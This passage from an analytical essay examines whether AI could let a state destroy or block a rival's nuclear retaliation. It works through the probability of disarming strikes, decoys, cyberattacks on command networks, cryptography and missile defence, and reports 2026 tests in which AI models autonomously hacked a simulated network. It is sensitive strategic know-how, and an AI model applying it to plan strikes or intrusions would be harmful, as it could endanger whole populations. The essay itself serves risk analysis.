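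Simple countermeasures work only if crews have practised them and start them in time, so they may do little against the surprise peacetime attack that Pimpale describes.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 sorties against Iraqi Scud missile forces. The US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that the sorties had destroyed a single mobile launcher, partly because the Iraqis used convincing decoys. Sensors are far better now, but the war shows that a technological lead large enough to win every battle may still not be enough to find well-hidden launchers.

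China has long lived with doubts about its arsenal. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China could have retaliated after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 or the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found retaliation "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu concludes that China set a very low standard for effective deterrence, accepting that a first strike might succeed as long as the attacker couldn't be sure it would.

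These results describe China's arsenal when it was much smaller, before it built its new silo fields and deployed longer-range submarine missiles. The absence of an attack also doesn't prove that uncertain retaliation deterred one, since perhaps neither superpower wanted to attack. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of studies on mobile missiles, submarines, command and control and missile defence (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction). The studies suggest that American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining".

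### Destroying all 110 targets

Suppose a state has 100 missile trucks and ten submarines at sea. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all 110 is about 33 percent (0.99^110). To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each.

That last figure means only about one attempt in 10,000 can fail for any reason, including a flat tyre, a software fault or a misread photograph. Nobody expects complicated weapons to come close to that reliability in their first use, so many strategists dismiss the idea of a disarming strike on a large mobile force.

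Like the earlier calculation for 200 launchers, this one assumes that each target's survival is independent of the others'. If a single factor determines whether many targets survive, the chance of destroying all of them can be much higher, although the average number of survivors stays the same. In each row below, every target has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, and 1.1 targets survive on average.

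| How the outcomes are linked | Chance of destroying all 110 | If the attack falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Each target separately | 33% | One or two usually survive |
| In 11 groups of ten | 90% | Ten usually survive |
| All together | 99% | All 110 survive |

Outcomes tend to be linked when they depend on a single technical discovery. If every Chinese submarine used the same pump, and AI learned to recognise its sound, the Americans might find all ten or none. Linked outcomes make complete success more likely but failure much worse, since an attack that left 110 launchers would lead to the destruction of the attacker's own cities. In the earlier war example, the attacker gained only if the chance of retaliation was below 1 percent, so it would gain nothing even in the case shown in the last row. A defender can protect itself by using different kinds of launchers, engines, routes and hiding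 places, so that no single discovery exposes its whole force.

The attacker also has to know its true success rate per target. If an AI system predicts 99.99 percent, but the attacker's planners think 90 percent is equally likely, their chance of destroying every target is about 49 percent. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the method works, and adding more weapons would do little to remove it. The planners could test parts of the method by secretly following submarines in peacetime, as the Americans did in the Cold War, but they couldn't test how the targets would behave under attack.

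### Decoys and hard problems

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI is at least as likely to thicken the fog of war as to clear it. One reason is that AI can help a defender deceive the attacker's sensors. The other is that some computational problems become so hard as they grow that even very powerful computers can't be sure of solving them.

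Tracking many similar trucks through occasional photographs is a problem of this kind. A satellite might photograph 20 identical trucks, then photograph them again an hour later in different places. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in the first photograph to those in the second, but a standard method finds the best match almost instantly. With three or more photographs, finding the best set of matches is in general NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

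This kind of hardness protects the hider less than it seems to, because an attacker doesn't need the exact best answer or a method that works in the worst case. Approximate methods have long tracked large numbers of aircraft and ships well enough for practical use. If every truck carries a missile, an attacker who plans to destroy all 20 trucks doesn't need to know which is which.

A lack of information is a more serious obstacle. If the trucks drive into a long tunnel with several exits and half of them stay inside, photographs of the roads may not show where the rest of the missiles are. Stefanick cites studies finding that when false alarms become too dense, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. More capable AI can make better use of poor data, but it can't recover facts that the data don't contain. So Geist's conclusion seems more secure than his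 argument from computational hardness.

Decoys create both kinds of difficulty. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and 900 dummies. Aiming two warheads at each of them would take 2,000 warheads, more than half the American stockpile. Software that recognised 95 percent of the launchers and mistook 5 percent of the dummies for launchers would produce a list of 140 targets and miss five real launchers. If AI reduced both errors to 1 percent, the list would shrink to 108 targets but still miss one real launcher on average.

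A cheap dummy may fool a camera but not radar or a heat sensor. If AI compares data from all three, and checks whether a suspected launcher ever receives fuel, food or orders, a convincing decoy becomes much more expensive. The state hiding its launchers can respond by making real ones look like dummies or ordinary lorries, which may be cheaper than making dummies look real. Falling production costs would also help that state, since drones that imitate trucks are easier to build than missiles.

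Submarine decoys are already fairly simple. Stefanick notes that an underwater loudspeaker can play a recording of a real submarine, and that shallow water removes many of the high frequencies that would reveal it as a recording. Russia has developed a large underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and draw hunters away. Its advertised range of 1,400 kilometres would let it cover much of a bastion. Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, whom Stefanick cites, suggest that deception may be AI's "killer app" in war. Stefanick expects AI to improve submarine decoys but not revolutionise them, because they already work quite well.

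The hider also has better data. China can record its own submarines in its own waters every day of the year and use the recordings to train software that finds intruders or designs quieter machinery. The United States has to record Chinese submarines from a distance, and some of its recordings may become obsolete when China installs a new pump or propeller.

A state far behind in AI can't easily test whether its hiding methods work. It can search for its own submarines with its own software and fix whatever gives them away, but a rival with much better software might still find submarines that pass every test. The lagging state's best protection is then concealment that doesn't depend on predicting how the rival will search, such as deep tunnels, random movement and several very different kinds of launcher. China has the money and territory for all of these. North Korea and Pakistan have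 far fewer launchers and much less room to hide them, so they would have reason to worry about an AI lead much sooner.

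## Whether AI can block or intercept retaliation

An attacker that fails to find every submarine and missile truck could still escape retaliation if the surviving crews never receive an order to fire, or if defences stop everything they launch. Neither method requires locating the survivors, but either would have to be extremely reliable. In the earlier war example, attacking was worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below 1 percent. To meet that threshold against ten surviving missiles, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one, assuming the outcomes are independent.

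### Cutting off the order

Governments duplicate much of their nuclear command and control because a single failure could be fatal. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and ground radars detect the missiles themselves. Airborne command posts keep moving, and the curve of the earth hides them from distant radar. The networks use different frequencies and software, and some parts may not be digital.

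Suppose a state has five separate ways to send an order to its submarines, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all five is only about 59 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of disabling all five, the attacker would need about a 99.8 percent chance against each. As with hidden launchers, the calculation fails if the five routes share a weakness.

Winter-Levy thinks AI will do little against a deep bunker, because the obstacle is rock, not a lack of information. He considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, and also the hardest to assess. Weaknesses almost certainly exist, but an attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, which raises the risk of discovery. It could also test its software only on a model of the network, whose details are among its rival's best-kept secrets.

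He suggests that a cyberattack might at best buy time. How much that helps the attacker depends on the weapon. In the earlier search of a bastion, where two attack submarines needed 63 days to sweep each area, a three-day delay in sending orders would give them less than a 5 percent chance of finding any particular missile submarine. Its crew could still fire on the fourth day. But the attacker already knows where missile silos are, so a delay of half an hour could allow it to destroy a state's whole silo force. China's plan to launch on warning is therefore much easier to disrupt than its submarines' ability to retaliate later.

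### Retaliation without a government

Killing a country's leaders and silencing every transmitter might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order the commander to retaliate or to hold fire, and no enemy knows which. If an attacker thought the two equally likely, it would face about a 50 percent chance of retaliation from a single surviving submarine, far more than the 1 percent it could accept.

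Winter-Levy describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, as designed to trigger retaliation automatically if the national leadership appeared to have been destroyed. Soviet officers who worked on it have described a less automatic system, which leaders would activate in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the general staff was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire as they flew over the country. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

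A government can also authorize nuclear retaliation in advance. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an immediate, automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. These arrangements remove much of the benefit of attacking the leadership, and they are attractive to a state that is falling behind in AI because they are cheap and need no advanced technology.

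They also make it easier for a nuclear war to start by mistake. Suppose a system of delegated launch has a one in 1,000 chance each year of firing when nobody has attacked. Over 20 years, the chance is about 2 percent. If a nuclear war is again a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is about 20, compared with the 50 that the state's whole share of the disputed prize was worth. A government might still accept this risk if it believed its rival was close to being able to stop it from retaliating, but that would be a very bad decision if the belief was wrong.

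China has announced no such arrangement, and Xi Jinping's distrust of his officers makes delegation unlikely. Of the three largest nuclear powers, China probably has the most to fear from an attack on its leadership. It could reduce that danger without any new technology by keeping more submarines at sea with warheads aboard and orders to follow if the leadership is destroyed, but Xi would have to trust the crews.

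### What AI hackers did in 2026

AI has improved faster at hacking than at any other skill that bears on a first strike. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. As recently as April, the institute reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate way in. Zero Energy was better protected and had no deliberate way in.

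Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments on it and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

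*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists conditions that made the task easier. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's important security features, and the software was missing recent updates. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for an intruder. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside.

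That error matters a lot for nuclear command and control. A military network's most important protection may be an air gap, meaning that it has no connection to other networks. Delaney argues that states can isolate nuclear command systems thoroughly enough to avoid disabling cyberattacks. The British test began with the attacker already connected, so it provides almost no evidence about whether AI could cross an air gap. Isolation isn't perfect. Stuxnet reached Iranian equipment that was not connected to the internet. Isolated systems still need repairs, updates and people, and an attacker could use any of these to gain access.

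Another reason for caution is that the models learned by experimenting on the target for hours while nobody responded. An attacker outside an isolated network usually can't see the results of its experiments, and one inside a closely watched network may get to run very few before somebody notices. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 100 percent of the tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the score for evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

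Some of the test's conditions make it more relevant to armed forces than it might seem. Zorz notes that few organisations still run everything on their own premises, as the simulated company did, but military networks are often run this way. Armed forces also tend to keep equipment for decades, so missing updates are plausible. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute regards the result as a minimum because more money or a skilled human partner could help the models do better.

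For a state behind in AI, the most worrying result may be GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. OpenAI released Sol in July, only four months before the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A defender that used Sol to look for weaknesses in this network would have found no complete way in, though it might have with more time. Astra found a complete way in on every attempt. So a lagging state would find it as hard to test its command network as to test how well its submarines hide.

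The 2026 tests make it plausible that an AI leader could disrupt ordinary military networks, including some that support nuclear forces. They provide little evidence about whether it could disable every isolated, redundant channel at once. Even if it did, British submarines would still carry the prime minister's written instructions for what to do after a nuclear attack.

### Codes that AI can break and codes it can't

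An attacker that can't disable a network might try to read or forge its messages. Fearon's argument that deterrence will survive relies partly on encryption, and that reliance began to look less safe in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the codes that keep internet traffic secure. These weaknesses come from the mathematics behind the codes, so they were always there. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public and have not published their methods.

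The US National Security Agency had already responded by advising operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Neither the agency nor the companies named the affected methods. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

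RSA and elliptic curves are forms of public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up a private connection or check each other's signatures. Its security depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve in practice, which nobody has proved. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new standards, which rely on different mathematical problems, but nobody has proved that those are hard either. Fearon's argument is therefore weaker wherever it assumes that a code will stay secure because no one has yet broken it.

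A nuclear command system doesn't have to depend on public-key cryptography for its most important messages, because officers can deliver secret codes by hand in advance. If the codes are truly random and each is used only once, there is no mathematical problem an attacker could solve to break them.

For example, suppose a one-digit order is 7 and the secret random digit is 8. The sender adds them to get 15, drops the ten and transmits 5. A submarine with the same secret digit subtracts 8, adds back the ten and recovers 7. An enemy who intercepts the 5 learns nothing about the order, because it could be 0 with a secret digit of 5, 1 with a secret digit of 4, and so on. Each of the ten possible orders is exactly as likely as it was before the message. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this kind of code, called a one-time pad, is perfectly secret. Being more intelligent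 doesn't help an enemy break it, just as it doesn't help anyone predict Fearon's coin toss.

Random codes can also protect against forged orders. If a crew obeys only a message that includes a secret eight-digit number, and accepts only one attempt, even a superintelligent forger has a one in 100 million chance of guessing the number.

The proof covers only the mathematics, not how the pads are made and used. In the 1940s Soviet officials reused some of their one-time pads, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic. A spy can photograph a codebook, and a faulty machine can produce numbers that aren't really random. Encryption also can't stop an enemy from jamming a message. One-time pads need a secret key as long as the messages themselves, so they suit a short launch order much better than the constant flow of data from radars and satellites. An attacker that broke other codes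 might be able to corrupt that data and confuse a state's early warning, though it couldn't forge the order to fire.

The publicity helped the weaker side in this case because the warning also reached Beijing and Moscow. Next time, an AI leader might keep such a discovery secret. Even a state that knows of the danger may respond slowly. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

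### Stopping a missile in flight

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a defender faces different problems in each of the flight's three phases. The engines burn for the first three to five minutes, and infrared satellites can easily detect their heat. The warhead then coasts through space for about 20 minutes and comes down through the atmosphere in about one minute.

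While a missile's engines burn, it is bright, fragile and has not yet released its warheads, so a single hit can destroy all of them. But the interceptor must already be close by. Once the missile is coasting, the defender has more time but must also tell warheads from decoys. With no air to slow it, a one-kilogram balloon travels alongside a warhead weighing several hundred kilograms. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so it looks like the decoys. When they reach the atmosphere, the balloons slow and burn up, but by then the defender has less than a minute left and can protect only a small area around each battery.

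Hitting a warhead is also difficult. If the interceptor and the warhead approach each other at 10 kilometres per second, a timing error of one ten-thousandth of a second means a miss of one metre.

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California to hit warheads as they coast through space. They have hit the target in somewhat more than half of their tests. If each works 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the operators fire four at each incoming missile, they can engage 11 missiles. They would have about a 97 percent chance of stopping any one missile, but about a 25 percent chance of letting at least one of the 11 through. If each missile also released two perfect decoys, 44 interceptors would be enough for only three missiles.

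Intercepting a missile in a test is also easier than in war. *Shielded from Oversight*, a 2016 study by Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, with George Lewis and David Wright, concluded that the US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system had not demonstrated that it could stop a missile under realistic conditions. The American Physical Society's 2025 study, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, considered only North Korean missiles, which are much less numerous and sophisticated than Russian or Chinese ones. It still judged that a reliable defence would be very difficult to build and expected many of the main problems to remain unsolved for at least 15 years.

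AI could help with some of the problems of missile defense. It could predict the paths of incoming objects faster and combine data from many sensors to detect slight differences in how they wobble or cool. It might also help engineers design lighter interceptors. But software that recognises decoys has to learn from examples, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals have strong reasons to hide theirs. They could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data. If a rival keeps its best decoys for an actual war, the leader's AI will have about 20 minutes to distinguish them from warheads without having encountered them before.

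*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that missile defences would only have to intercept the missiles that survived a first strike. If three survived and each had a 97 percent chance of being intercepted, the attacker would face about a 9 percent chance of being hit. That is much lower than the risk from 200 missiles, but several times too high for an attacker that needs the risk below 1 percent.

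### Golden Dome

In 2025 US President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, a national missile shield later named Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be working in about three years. By March 2026 the official estimate was $185 billion. The US Space Force has paid several companies to develop prototype orbiting interceptors, but a working constellation is still a long way off.

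Outside estimates are much higher. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that orbiting interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system meant to stop one or two North Korean missiles. Winter-Levy cited about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might block North Korea's whole arsenal but definitely not Russia's. The estimates differ mostly because they are for different systems. If AI cut the $3.5 trillion cost tenfold, the United States would pay about $17.5 billion a year, a quarter of what it spends on nuclear weapons. North Korea therefore has good reason to worry, because the United States could afford a defence against its arsenal, but there would still be no defence against Russia's.

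### Interceptors on the wrong side of the world

Pimpale imagines AI making it affordable to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, close enough to some enemy missiles to hit them while their engines burn. But a satellite in low orbit can't stay above China. It circles the earth about every 90 minutes, so most of the constellation is always over oceans and other countries.

As a rough calculation, suppose a missile's engines burn for three minutes and the defender needs one minute to detect it and decide to fire. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres per second for the remaining two minutes can reach targets within about 480 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about one part in 700 of the earth's surface, so if the interceptors are spread evenly, only about one in 700 is close enough. Choosing orbits that avoid the poles improves this ratio somewhat. If the missile's engines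 burn out a minute sooner, the interceptor has only one minute to fly, so the radius halves and the defender needs four times as many interceptors.

More detailed modelling produces similarly large numbers. The American Physical Society's study estimated that the United States would need about 16,000 orbiting interceptors to counter ten solid-fuelled North Korean missiles launched in quick succession, or about 1,600 for each missile.

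This greatly changes the cost-exchange ratio in Pimpale's example, in which AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still costs $1 million. If one interceptor in 20 is in range, which is a generous assumption, the leader has to buy 20, for $2 million, to stop each additional missile. It then pays twice as much as its rival instead of a tenth as much. The table changes one assumption at a time.

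| Assumption | Leader's cost to stop one more $1 million missile |
|---|---|
| One interceptor in 20 is in range | $2 million |
| One in 10 is in range | $1 million |
| One in 20, with two fired at each missile | $4 million |
| One in 20, replaced every five years for 20 years | $8 million |
| One in 1,600 is in range | $160 million |
| One in 20, after a first strike that destroys 90% of missiles | $0.2 million |

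One in 20 is generous because an interceptor would need a reach of about 2,900 kilometres, which would take 12 minutes to cover at the same speed. The missile's engines would have stopped long before then, and it could have released its warheads and decoys. It is therefore hard for the leader to have more interceptors in range without also having more objects to hit.

Different assumptions could still turn the cost ratio in the leader's favour. The price of the missile is probably the weakest part of the example, since $1 million is very little for a weapon that can cross an ocean. If a missile and its silo or truck cost $10 million, the $2 million spent to stop it would be only a fifth of its price. If the surviving missiles were launched in five separate waves, with enough time between them for fresh interceptors to move into range, the same 20 interceptors could stop five missiles, at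 $400,000 per missile. An attack on command and control could therefore help the leader by making retaliation less coordinated, even if it didn't prevent it.

A first strike changes the ratio most. If it stops nine out of ten missiles from launching, the rival has to spend $10 million on ten more missiles to have one more survivor, and the leader can offset that with $2 million of interceptors, not counting the cost of the first strike. Orbiting interceptors could therefore be useful after a first strike even if they couldn't stop an intact arsenal. But at one in 1,600, even a first strike this effective isn't enough, because the leader would still pay $16 million to offset each additional $1 million missile.

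The rival can also choose where and when to launch. If it fired many missiles at once from one region, they would face only the interceptors above that region. With 20,000 interceptors in orbit, the leader could stop 1,000 missiles at once if one in 20 interceptors were in range, but only 12 if one in 1,600 were. The rival might also shoot down some of the satellites first and launch through the gap.

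AI could make each interceptor cheaper and speed up decisions about using it, but it can't keep a satellite above one country. Whether a missile shield would work depends more on how fast interceptors fly, how long enemy missiles' engines burn and how many missiles survive a first strike than on how good the software is.

### Weapons that don't fly through space

A perfect defence against long-range ballistic missiles wouldn't protect a country from a bomb that arrived some other way. Cruise missiles and some newer gliding weapons fly low enough to pass under interceptors designed to work in space. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone the size of a small submarine, is supposed to travel thousands of kilometres and explode near a coast. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power.

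Poseidon would take almost three days to cross 7,000 kilometres of ocean at 100 kilometres per hour, and defenders might hear it coming. The delay hardly matters for retaliation, because the threat of losing a port city three days later should deter an attack about as well as the threat of losing it within the hour. A state can also develop such a weapon without leading in AI.

In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon describes smuggling bombs, which needs even less technology. A state might hide nuclear weapons in or near its rival's territory in peacetime, so that interceptors would have no chance to stop them. This would be harder than smuggling drones into Russia, as Ukraine did, because a nuclear weapon gives off radiation and its owner would guard it far more closely.

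These weapons support Fearon's claim that a missile shield wouldn't abolish deterrence, but they are worse for their owners than missiles in submarines and silos. A nuclear reactor small enough for a missile or drone is dangerous even in tests. In 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site on the White Sea killed at least five specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials linked it to Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia has developed partly to get around American defences.

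A hidden bomb is even more dangerous. Its owner can't easily inspect it, move it in a crisis or be sure that the agents guarding it will obey orders. Thieves might find it. If the rival's police found it, their government would probably conclude that an attack was under way and have to decide within hours how many other bombs there were. The bomb also can't deter anyone while it stays secret, so the owner has to hint that it exists, which gives the rival a strong reason to search for it.

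*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions an even more desperate option, a huge bomb that a state would explode on its own soil to spread radioactive fallout across the world. No interceptor could stop it. But it would also kill the state's own people and people in countries outside the war, so a rival might doubt that anyone would use it. An accidental explosion would also be a catastrophe for everyone.

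## How speed, certainty and doubt affect deterrence

A government would plan to explode a huge bomb on its own soil only if it had run out of better ways to retaliate, or feared it soon would. How close a state comes to that point depends on how fast its rival turns better AI into working weapons and sensors, and how fast the state can repair its own forces. It also depends on what leaders believe, since they must decide before anyone knows whether a first strike would work.

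Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is likely to be whether AI progress produces an advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, there is a window of vulnerability in which a first strike is unusually likely to succeed. This can happen even without a sudden improvement in AI, because a government may leave itself exposed by spending five years arguing about whether its submarines are still safe.

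### Gains that a rival can and can't see

In an earlier example, the lagging state began work on a countermeasure the same day the AI leader began work on the threat. In practice, the lagging state has to notice the threat first. Suppose a countermeasure takes two years. If the leader spends four years building interceptors and the lagging state spots the construction after one, the countermeasure is ready a year before the interceptors are. Now suppose the leader instead improves the software that analyses its sonar recordings, which takes six months. If the lagging state finds out three years after that work began, its countermeasure is ready at the end of the fifth year, and it is exposed for four and a half years.

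Winter-Levy draws the same distinction. Other states would see a huge missile shield being built, but they might never learn that American analysts had become much better at processing data the analysts already had.

A rival might still discover a hidden gain through spies, or by noticing that American submarines turn up near its own too often to be chance. It can also change its submarines' behaviour regularly without waiting for evidence. If Chinese crews changed their routes and radio habits every year, and each change stopped the American software from working until engineers retrained it, no hidden gain would last much more than a year. Changing habits works less well against software that recognises a submarine's pump or propeller, because a navy can replace those parts only when the submarine is in the shipyard.

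The leader also needs several parts of its rival's deterrent to be vulnerable at the same time. Suppose American forces could find every Chinese submarine during two years of each decade and every missile truck during two years of each decade, and the timing of the two was independent. On average, they could find both for only about five months per decade. AI would make an overlap more likely, since one advance in pattern recognition might help find both.

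Armed forces are slow to use new technology. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucratic change to take much longer than a technical breakthrough. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that having the best technology is less than half of what it takes to turn it into military power. One of his examples is the American Civil War, in which Union generals kept using muzzle-loaders because they distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles, though the newer designs were mature. But these delays matter least for the gains that are hardest to see, such as a new sonar program, which an intelligence agency can install without reorganising an army.

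In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and at different times in different fields. Many of its benefits would take years to arrive, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. He concludes that no single moment will let one country dominate the others.

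Unevenness is only partly reassuring, though. An AI system that was mediocre at biology but very good at recognising submarines would do little for the economy but great harm to deterrence. The jump in the British hacking test from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra within four months suggests that small steps can also come too quickly for a defence ministry to keep up with. Mazarr's argument is stronger against the fear that everything will become vulnerable at once.

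### If 30 warheads survive

Suppose the United States temporarily gained the ability to destroy 95 percent of an arsenal of 600 warheads. On average, 30 would survive. If each arrived on its own missile without decoys, the 44 American interceptors could fire four shots at each of 11 missiles, and about 19 warheads would get through. If each killed 300,000 people, almost six million Americans would die, more than ten times the number of Americans who died in the Second World War.

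Strategists disagree about how much this prospect should deter a president who would otherwise face 600 warheads. Winter-Levy described two views. Most academics accept the logic of assured destruction, which holds that an attacker who can't destroy nearly all of an enemy's arsenal gains little from destroying more of it, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that an enemy will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States can limit the damage.

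The disagreement matters more for some decisions than for others. In the earlier war example, full retaliation counted as a loss of 1,000. The table shows what an attacker's leaders would do if they were certain that 30 warheads would survive and hit their country, depending on how bad they think that would be.

| How leaders see 30 warheads | Loss | Start a war over a prize of 100? | Start a war over a prize of 1,000? | In a crisis, strike first if the chance of a full enemy attack is above |
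|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twentieth as bad as 600 | 50 | No | Yes | 5% |
| Two-fifths as bad | 400 | No | No | 40% |
| Nearly as bad | 900 | No | No | 90% |

Even in the first row, an attacker that already holds 50 stands to gain only 10 (60 minus 50) from a war over a prize of 100. So 30 surviving warheads should deter an ordinary war of conquest, whichever view is right. Damage limitation becomes dangerous when leaders think the stakes are enormous or that a nuclear war is about to start anyway. A president who thought there was a 10 percent chance that China was about to launch everything would strike first under the assumptions in the first row, but not under those in the other two.

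Some leaders have talked as if the last row were right. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that any real political leader would consider the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb a catastrophic blunder. Zhang (2026) writes in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Zhang adds that Mao's successors considered their force sufficient in the 1980s once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and stopped building.

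But the US government has for decades bought weapons that make sense mainly if the number of survivors matters. Nobody knows which view a president would take in a crisis, and Winter-Levy is right that this is more a political question than a technical one. The average of 30 may also be misleading, because in the earlier calculations one shared weakness could leave either no survivors or hundreds.

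### A plan nobody can rehearse

It takes about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a machine fails less than once in 100 uses. A president considering a disarming first strike would have no complete trials of the strike to rely on.

Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine someone telling the president that an AI system knew, with 100 percent certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might doubt the claim, or might believe it but still not be sure enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy added that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but have a much vaguer idea of the consequences of losing an AI race. This should make them more afraid of a failed first strike than of waiting.

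Horowitz gives a reason to worry that they might trust the system anyway. He argues that people often trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later learn what it can do. Too much trust leads to automation bias, in which people hand over judgments they could make better themselves. In experiments he cites, people who monitored a system with the help of a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its mistaken advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

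Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also found that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it. That probably describes many presidents and generals. They would find it hard to ignore an AI system that had been right about the economy, the weather and a dozen foreign crises, even though those successes wouldn't show that it could find every Chinese submarine. Still, a first strike would need the cooperation of many people, and some of them would presumably ask how the system's ability to find the submarines had been checked.

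### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American leaders never used this advantage to disarm the Soviet Union or force it out of Eastern Europe. Winter-Levy says they didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

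These reasons probably mattered, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But the monopoly was also less useful than it sounds, since the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, while a very large Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe. An American attack would probably have started a long war. The monopoly didn't intimidate Moscow much either, as Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948.

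Larger powers have shown restraint since then too. American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969. Neither government went ahead, but both considered it seriously, and an AI leader might have a much better plan than they did.

The US nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. In 1949, US intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. A government that expects to keep its AI lead for five years could make the same mistake and have less time to use that lead than it had planned.

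### States that could rebuild

A newer argument is that AI could make retaliation hurt less. If robots ran most of a country's factories, its factories and computers were spread over a huge area, and its software was backed up, the country could lose most of its industry and rebuild within a few years. Its government would no longer need millions of workers to stay powerful. It might therefore accept losses that no government would accept today.

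Suppose that deaths and economic destruction each account for half of the loss of 1,000 in the war example. If automation cut the economic half from 500 to 50, the total loss would be 550, and the chance of retaliation below which the attacker gains from war would rise only slightly, from 1 percent to 1.8 percent. If the attacker's government also stopped caring about its citizens' deaths, the loss would fall to 50 and this threshold would rise to 20 percent. The argument therefore relies much more on leaders being indifferent to deaths than on automation limiting economic losses.

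Some governments may be that callous, but a rival could target things they do care about, such as the leaders' bunkers, or power stations and chip factories, which are large and hard to replace. Today's AI industry is also concentrated, relying on a small number of chip factories and on data centres visible from space.

Automation might change how states behave in a crisis before it led any state to start a nuclear war deliberately. In the earlier auction of risks, a state that stood to gain 50 and lose 1,000 would accept a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. If it stood to lose only 550, it would accept about 9 percent. It would take greater risks over smaller stakes, making an accidental nuclear war more likely.

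### What doubt does by itself

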